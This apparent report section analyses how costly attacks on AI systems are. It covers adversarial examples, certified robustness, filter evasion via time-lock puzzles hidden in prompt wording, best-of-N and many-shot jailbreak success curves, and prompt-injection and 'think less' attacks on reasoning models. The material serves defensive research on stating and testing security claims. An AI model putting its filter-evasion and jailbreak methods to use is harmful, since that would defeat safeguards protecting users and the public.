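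This too has no effect on practical costs. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility if the input has fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves Anthropic's version. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the improved version would start to beat older methods at about 2^420 clauses, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266).

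Researchers had derived hundreds of lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker assumption from 1990 that the new algorithms don't contradict. That assumption rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99). For n = 1,000, this lowers the exponent from 1,000 to about 933.

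All these results are asymptotic, meaning they describe how the work grows as inputs get larger. An attacker only has to do the work for one particular size. The 2026 quantum algorithm for structured lattices is another asymptotic advance that doesn't yet threaten the keys in use. By contrast, SHA-1 comes in only one size, so no asymptotic assumption applied to it, but better algorithms still greatly reduced the computation needed to find collisions.

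Even a small asymptotic improvement can be a warning, because it removes a reason to think that larger ones are impossible. Gasarch suggests assuming that nobody can solve 3SUM in fewer than n^1.5 steps, at least until AI produces an algorithm that does. For 3-SAT, Majdoddin estimates that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's new one can help with general formulas of fewer than about 2^6,000 variables, so a practical improvement would need a different idea.

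### Attacking a classifier is NP-hard

Proofs of hardness exist for machine learning too. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) covers networks built from addition, multiplication by constants and ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The paper proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any permitted change to an input alters the label such a network assigns.

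Their reduction starts from 3-SAT and uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute a formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

For each clause of a logical formula, a ReLU network can compute a value that is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. The network adds up these values and outputs "yes" only if the total equals the number of clauses. If the attacker can set each input only to 0 or 1, changing the label from "no" to "yes" means finding inputs that satisfy the formula. A full proof also has to deal with values in between. An algorithm that could quickly attack every ReLU network would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

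The developer's task is harder than the attacker's, because the developer has to find parameters for which every altered input fails, while an attacker needs only one altered input that works. Marro and Lombardi proved that the developer's problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even if the network has to be robust around only one original input. Computer scientists expect such problems to stay hard even for a machine that could solve NP problems instantly. Marro and Lombardi think this difference in difficulty helps to explain why attackers keep defeating new defences.

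Neither theorem gives a minimum cost for attacking a real trained network. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the network in the proof computes a formula that could be arbitrarily difficult. In Marro and Lombardi's experiments on small image classifiers, seven standard attacks used together found changes that were on average only 2% to 5% larger than the smallest change that would alter the label.

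An attack usually still succeeds if it finds a change slightly larger than necessary. Suppose the limit is 8 brightness levels per pixel value and the smallest successful change is 5. An attack that overshoots by 5% finds a change of 5.25, which is within the limit. The overshoot matters only if the smallest successful change is between about 7.6 and 8. The attacker therefore usually doesn't need the exact optimum, which may take an enormous amount of computation to find.

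Cryptographers generate problems that are hard on average, not just in the worst case. For example, no published method lets an ordinary computer factor the product of two large random primes in a practical time, except in rare cases. For some lattice problems, random instances are provably as hard as the worst ones. Nobody has a comparable way to train an ordinary image classifier so that attacks on it are hard.

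Marro and Lombardi also describe a way for the defender to gain the advantage. Their checker, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on each input to see whether a nearby input has a different label. Fooling it with a change beyond the intended limit is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, while running it is only NP-hard. But solving an NP-hard problem for every input is practical only for small networks. With ordinary inexact attacks, the checker gives only a partial guarantee.

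### Robustness against limited computation

In 2019 Sanjam Garg and colleagues showed that a classifier can be robust against every attacker with realistic computing power even though adversarial examples exist. They used digital signatures. A simplified version with photographs works like this:

1. A trusted camera signs each photograph, using a secret key to compute a number that depends on every pixel.
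2. The classifier receives the photograph and the signature, and checks them against each other with a public key.
3. If the check fails, the classifier reports tampering. Otherwise it labels the photograph as usual.

An attacker who changes even one pixel needs a new signature. Forging one should take about 2^128 operations if the signature scheme is rated at 128 bits. An attacker with unlimited computation could still forge it, so the classifier is protected only by the amount of computation required. Garg and colleagues also proved that a classifier can resist attackers with limited computation but not those with unlimited computation only if some problems in NP are hard on average. Proving that such a classifier works therefore requires either a hardness assumption or a solution to a problem at least as hard as P versus NP.

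The signature provides all the protection, and the network behind it is as easy to fool as before. Most classifiers have to accept unsigned inputs from strangers. Resizing or compressing a photograph also invalidates its signature, the same problem that fingerprints cause for image datasets. And if an attacker puts a misleading sticker on a real stop sign, the photograph still gets a valid signature, because the camera signs every photograph it takes.

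Cryptography can also make robustness computationally impractical for the defender. That same year, Akshay Degwekar and colleagues constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists but is very hard to learn. Each input contains the label twice. One copy is a single plain number, which is easy for a learner to find and for an attacker to change. The other is spread across the whole input, so small changes can't destroy it, but cryptography hides it from the learner. According to Marro and Lombardi's summary of one result, reaching 99% accuracy under attack is as hard as solving Learning Parity with Noise, a standard cryptographic problem in which a learner has to find a hidden rule from examples, some of which are wrong.

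These tasks show that a defender can't count on finding a robust classifier just because one exists. The tasks are artificial, though, and robust features may not be hidden this way in ordinary image recognition.

### Filters that run faster than the model

Companies that filter prompts want the filter to use much less computation than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no such filter can catch every harmful prompt. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but cannot be solved without a long computation.

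The standard puzzle is to square a number, keep the remainder after division by N, and repeat this on the result until t squarings are done. Someone who knows the prime factors of N can find the answer without doing all t squarings. Everyone else apparently has to do them one after another, so extra processors don't help. At a million squarings a second, a puzzle with t = 10 million takes ten seconds.

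The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the attacker can replace the random numbers with the hidden data and the text will still look like something the model might have written. The target model extracts the data, spends ten seconds solving the puzzle and follows the request. A filter that may run for only one second can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

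Ball and colleagues concede that a model built to look for puzzles hidden in its users' choice of words may be "contrived", and no ordinary chatbot does this. But some jailbreaks already use a milder version of the method, with ciphers or code words that the model can interpret and a simpler classifier misses.

A second proof concerns filters that check answers. Such a filter can fail even with more computation than the model if harmful answers can't be distinguished from safe ones without solving a puzzle. The proof depends on an unusual definition of harm and is less relevant to a filter that looks for, say, instructions for making a known weapon.

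Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no fast external filter is guaranteed to work for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside the model can't make it safe. A developer has to protect only one model and can test filters on it. The theorems also don't cover filters that use the model's internal activity, as the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ does.

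### Certified robustness

A certificate of robustness proves that no permitted change to a particular input can alter the label, so even a better optimiser cannot find one that does. Like the security of the one-time pad, this guarantee does not depend on limits to the attacker's computation. Jain and colleagues called in 2023 for certified bounds on that computation, but with present knowledge such bounds would have to rest on a hardness assumption.

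Randomised smoothing is the main method for large image classifiers. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and takes the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if the top label has a probability of at least p, and p is more than one half, no change smaller than

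R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share p of the bell curve below it. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28. If σ is 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, R is 0.64.

The proof works because changing the image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. For a small d, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the network's answers can't change much on average. In the worst case, the top label's probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a change of 0.3 can lower the probability from 90% to 75% at worst. It can't fall to 50%, where another label could win, until d reaches 0.64.

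The certificate covers only changes that are small by this measure. On a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, a radius of 0.64 covers a shift of about 3 brightness levels out of 255 in all 3,072 values. The usual limit in attacks on such images is 8 levels, which would require a radius of 1.74 and, with the same noise, a top-label probability of about 99.97%. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the same 0.64 radius covers a shift of less than half a level in every value. Rotating a picture slightly or adding a sticker can easily exceed the radius.

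More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the figure at a radius of 0.5 to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification, much as DiffPure does. Better attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy, but no attack within the radius can lower the certified 71%.

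Certification also takes a lot of computation. The defender can only estimate p, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to keep the chance of a wrong certificate at 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, this shows only that p is at least 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies, or nearly seven hours per image at 1,000 copies a second.

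Text needs a different kind of certificate, because replacing a word isn't a small change in this sense. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed one for suffix attacks. The defender removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and has a filter check the full prompt and every shortened version. If an attacker has added a suffix of up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of these 21 versions is the original request, so the suffix can't hide a request that the filter would have caught without it.

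If the attacker may instead insert the 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token request, there are more than 10^22 versions to check. The guarantee also covers only added text. It doesn't apply when an attacker rewrites the whole request as a persuasive story, because removing tokens from the story doesn't recover the original request for the filter to recognise.

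## How should a cost claim be stated, tested and revised?

Without a proof, a defender can only report what attackers have managed so far. A statement such as "jailbreaking our model is prohibitively expensive" can't be tested because it doesn't specify an attacker, an attack or a price. The table shows a testable version for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with figures from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The paper's attack repeatedly sends a forbidden request, with small random changes to the text, until one version works.

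| Part of the claim | Usable version |
| --- | --- |
| Access | Black-box, ignoring account bans |
| Attack class | Independent attempts with random changes to the text, and no other technique |
| Fixed cost | Close to zero, because the method is simple to program |
| Marginal cost | About $14 per 100 attempts, including a model that grades the answers |
| Success | 41% of 159 test requests within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and 78% within 10,000 |
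| Date | December 2024 |
| Void if | Someone reaches 78% with a tenth of the attempts, or the developer changes the model |

Leaving out one part of a cost claim can change its meaning. The UK AI Security Institute's $330 attack on Anthropic's classifiers, for example, looks far more expensive once development and account bans are counted. Leaving out the unit also makes a claim ambiguous. Hughes and colleagues don't specify whether their dollar figures cover one request or all 159, so an attack using a single request could cost as little as 1/159 of the stated figure.

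### Success at every budget

The success row gives three budgets because which of two models looks safer can depend on the budget. Suppose every forbidden request has a 1% chance of getting past model A on each attempt. For model B, half of the requests have a 50% chance and the other half 0.01%. With one attempt per request, the attacker succeeds on 1% of requests against A and 25% against B. With 500 attempts, the success rates are 99% against A and only 52% against B.

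The ranking of attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. On the first attempt, random changes to the text worked less often than a more sophisticated attack, but by the fifteenth they worked more often.

Plotting attack success against budget avoids this problem. It also makes the question of whether testers should assume unlimited computation less important, since readers can look up the success rate at the budget they think is realistic.

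### Extending the curve

Running 10,000 attempts on every request is expensive, so testers would like to run fewer and extrapolate. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate S after N attempts roughly follows a power law,

−log S = a · N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for a given model. Each tenfold increase in N therefore multiplies −log S by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, S was 41.2% at 100 attempts and 62.7% at 1,000. With natural logarithms, −log S fell from 0.887 to 0.467, a factor of 0.526. Another tenfold increase should lower it to 0.246, which corresponds to a success rate of 78.2%. The measured rate at 10,000 attempts was 78.0%.

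Forecasts aren't always this close. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the results of text attacks, and were wrong by 4.4 percentage points on average. They consistently underestimated attack success on the models that proved easiest to break.

The power law is surprising because the chance that N attempts at one request all fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of success per attempt. This chance falls exponentially with N, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the power law comes from averaging over requests. Easy requests succeed early, while a few very hard ones keep the average success rate below 100% for many more attempts. For a power law with exponent b, the density of requests near p = 0 must be proportional to p^(b−1). One model, Llama 3 8B, had no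 such group of very hard requests, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

A forecast therefore depends most on the hardest requests, which a short test measures least accurately. Feng and Liu's team dealt with this by estimating how p varies across requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simple baseline.

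Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation. In tests on small open models, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts would make a model look safer at 10,000 attempts than it is. Biroli's formula, which has five constants, predicted the share of unbroken requests to within a factor of about 1.2, while the method from Feng and Liu's team was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2. Most of these experiments added noise directly to the model's embeddings, so they are weaker evidence about attacks on hosted models.

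Biroli also found that the results depend heavily on which judge assesses the answers. One automated judge flagged 4.4% of a set of answers as harmful, and another flagged 0.3% of the same set. When people checked samples without knowing the judges' verdicts, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. A cost claim should therefore name the judge as well as the attack.

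### A new method moves the curve

All these forecasts assume the attacker keeps using the same method. Hughes and colleagues also combined their attack with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. On its own, this prefix worked on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The original attack took 6,000 attempts to succeed on 74% of them, while the combined attack took 218 by one count in the paper and 274 by another.

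The power law fitted above predicts a success rate of only 49% at 218 attempts, and predicts that reaching 89% would take about 156,000. The combined attack reached 89% in 6,000 attempts. A defender who had relied on the forecast would have overestimated the number of attempts needed by a factor of 26, even though the forecast was almost perfect for the original attack.

The saving in money is smaller because the provider charges for the long prefix on every attempt. But the combined attack still invalidates the claim in the table, since it exceeded 78% with far fewer than 10,000 attempts. Both attacks appeared in the same paper, so the claim was already out of date when it could first have been made.

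### Making the model think longer

Defenders can use more compute too. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a developer can let them do this for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers varied both the attacker's effort and the thinking time of two models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

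In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer, for instance by filling the passage with examples. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with malicious instructions planted in web pages.

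Longer thinking did not always help:

- When a language model reworded forbidden requests to sound innocent, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguous rules, since answering the reworded request may not have broken the model's policy.
- Attackers with white-box access who could set the model's embeddings freely soon succeeded almost every time.
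- A "think less" attack persuaded the model to cut its reasoning short. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. A provider can watch for unusually short reasoning.
- Sometimes the model got stuck in unproductive reasoning, which the researchers call "nerd sniping". At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most thinking than in the median case.

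Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five thinking-time settings it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the middle three. The highest setting therefore required about twice as many attempts as the lowest, which is about one extra bit of security.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 open models. One of them, QwQ-32B, resisted about 35% of prompt injections with up to 100 reasoning tokens and 75% with up to 16,000. If attempts are independent, allowing 160 times as much reasoning raises the average number of attempts an attacker needs from 1.5 to 4, a factor of 2.6.

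Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning gave no clear benefit against openly harmful requests. It also increased the risk if the attacker could read the reasoning, which might contain the secret or the harmful text. When such leaks counted as failures, one model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer.

Reasoning may help more when the harm is hard to notice. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes tests that scattered a harmful goal across a long text. A model's rate of safe responses rose from 27% at low reasoning effort to 65% at medium effort and 80% at high effort. Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning for a much smaller gain.

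Images are harder to defend this way. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, point out that in OpenAI's tests altered images still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest thinking level shown, down from 46%. In their own experiments, extra computation helped mainly when adversarial training had already made the model fairly robust. A developer who makes a cost claim about a reasoning model should therefore state the thinking level used, whether the attacker can see the reasoning, and which kinds of attack the tests covered.

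### How cryptographers put dates on estimates

Cryptographers have long published recommended key lengths along with how long each should remain secure. In 1996 seven researchers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ron Rivest, listed attackers ranging from a hacker with $400 to an intelligence agency with $300 million, and worked out what key lengths each could break. They recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an attacker can break keys about 13 bits longer after 20 years, which explains most of the 15-bit difference.

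ECRYPT, a European research programme, published similar recommendations between 2004 and 2018. Its last report has a "legacy" category, which Giry (2020) summarises as algorithms that are currently secure but have better alternatives. A related online calculator, *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry and Bulens, 2020), uses a method by the cryptographer Arjen Lenstra. The user can enter a year to get a key length, or a key length to get the year when it stops being adequate.

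NIST turns such estimates into deadlines. *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012) reproduces an older schedule that required organisations to stop protecting new data with 80-bit security by 2014, though they could still read old data. The schedule allowed 112-bit security until the end of 2030. NIST later proposed a timetable for public-key systems that a quantum computer could break. According to NAESB, a standards body for the energy industry, NIST would discourage 112-bit versions after 2030 and forbid all such systems after 2035.

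These deadlines allow for slow replacement. AppViewX's *A Closer Look at NIST's Deadlines to Deprecate Legacy Encryption Algorithms* cites NIST's estimate that a new standard takes 10 to 20 years to reach full use. The dates keep changing. In a December 2025 draft, NIST removed them from its general guidance on keys and pointed to a separate document. The 2035 timetable was still a draft in mid-2026, according to Encryption Consulting, and NIST now plans to bring it forward.

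Public contests test the estimates before anybody depends on them. NIST received 15 acceptable designs for AES and gave outsiders about two years to attack them before choosing a winner. The process also worked for SIKE, because the scheme was broken before NIST had made it a standard.

### What carries over to machine learning

Developers can copy cryptography's dates, list of attackers by budget and "legacy" label without any new mathematics. They can also hold public contests and have AI agents keep attacking a defence between contests. But AES has stayed the same since it was chosen, so every failed attack adds to the evidence that it is secure. A developer may replace a model within months, and failed attacks on the old version are then much weaker evidence about the new one.

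Cryptography's security margins are harder to copy because machine learning has no setting comparable to a cipher's key length, which a designer can increase with almost no extra work for the user. Longer reasoning comes closest, but in the QwQ-32B example, 160 times as much reasoning added less than two bits of security.

Developers of hosted models can replace a safeguard in days. They also don't need to protect past conversations against future jailbreaks, whereas encryption has to keep protecting a message after someone has intercepted it. An open-weight model is more like the intercepted message, because its developer can't recall the copies and attackers can keep working on them for years.

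### Calculating an expiry date

Suppose the best known attack costs C and the defender needs it to cost at least R. The margin is M = C/R. If the cost of an attack halves every h months, it falls to R after

h × log₂(M) months.

For example, if the best attack costs $16,000 and the defender requires attacks to cost at least $1,000, the ratio M is 16, and the cost has to halve four times to reach the minimum. If the halving time h is six months, the claim lasts 24 months. If replacing the defence takes three months, the developer should start by month 21. If h is really three months, the claim lasts only a year.

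The calculation assumes gradual change. A new method that divides an attack's cost by k immediately shortens the claim's life by h × log₂(k) months. If the cost of the attack in the example were divided by 28, the claim would lose 29 months and expire immediately.

The average rate of past breakthroughs is a poor guide to how long a security margin will last. The work needed to find a SHA-1 collision fell by about 19 bits between 1995 and 2020, or one bit every 16 months on average. At that rate, a ten-bit margin set in 2004 should have lasted more than 13 years, but a single paper lowered the estimate by 11 bits in 2005.

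A defender can treat a breakthrough as a separate risk instead. If the chance of one large enough to wipe out the margin is 10% a year, the claim has only a 59% chance of still holding after five years, even if hardware improves slowly. Nobody knows the chance for a particular defence, so a developer also needs to watch for the event that would void the claim and retest as soon as it happens, even if the expiry date is years away.
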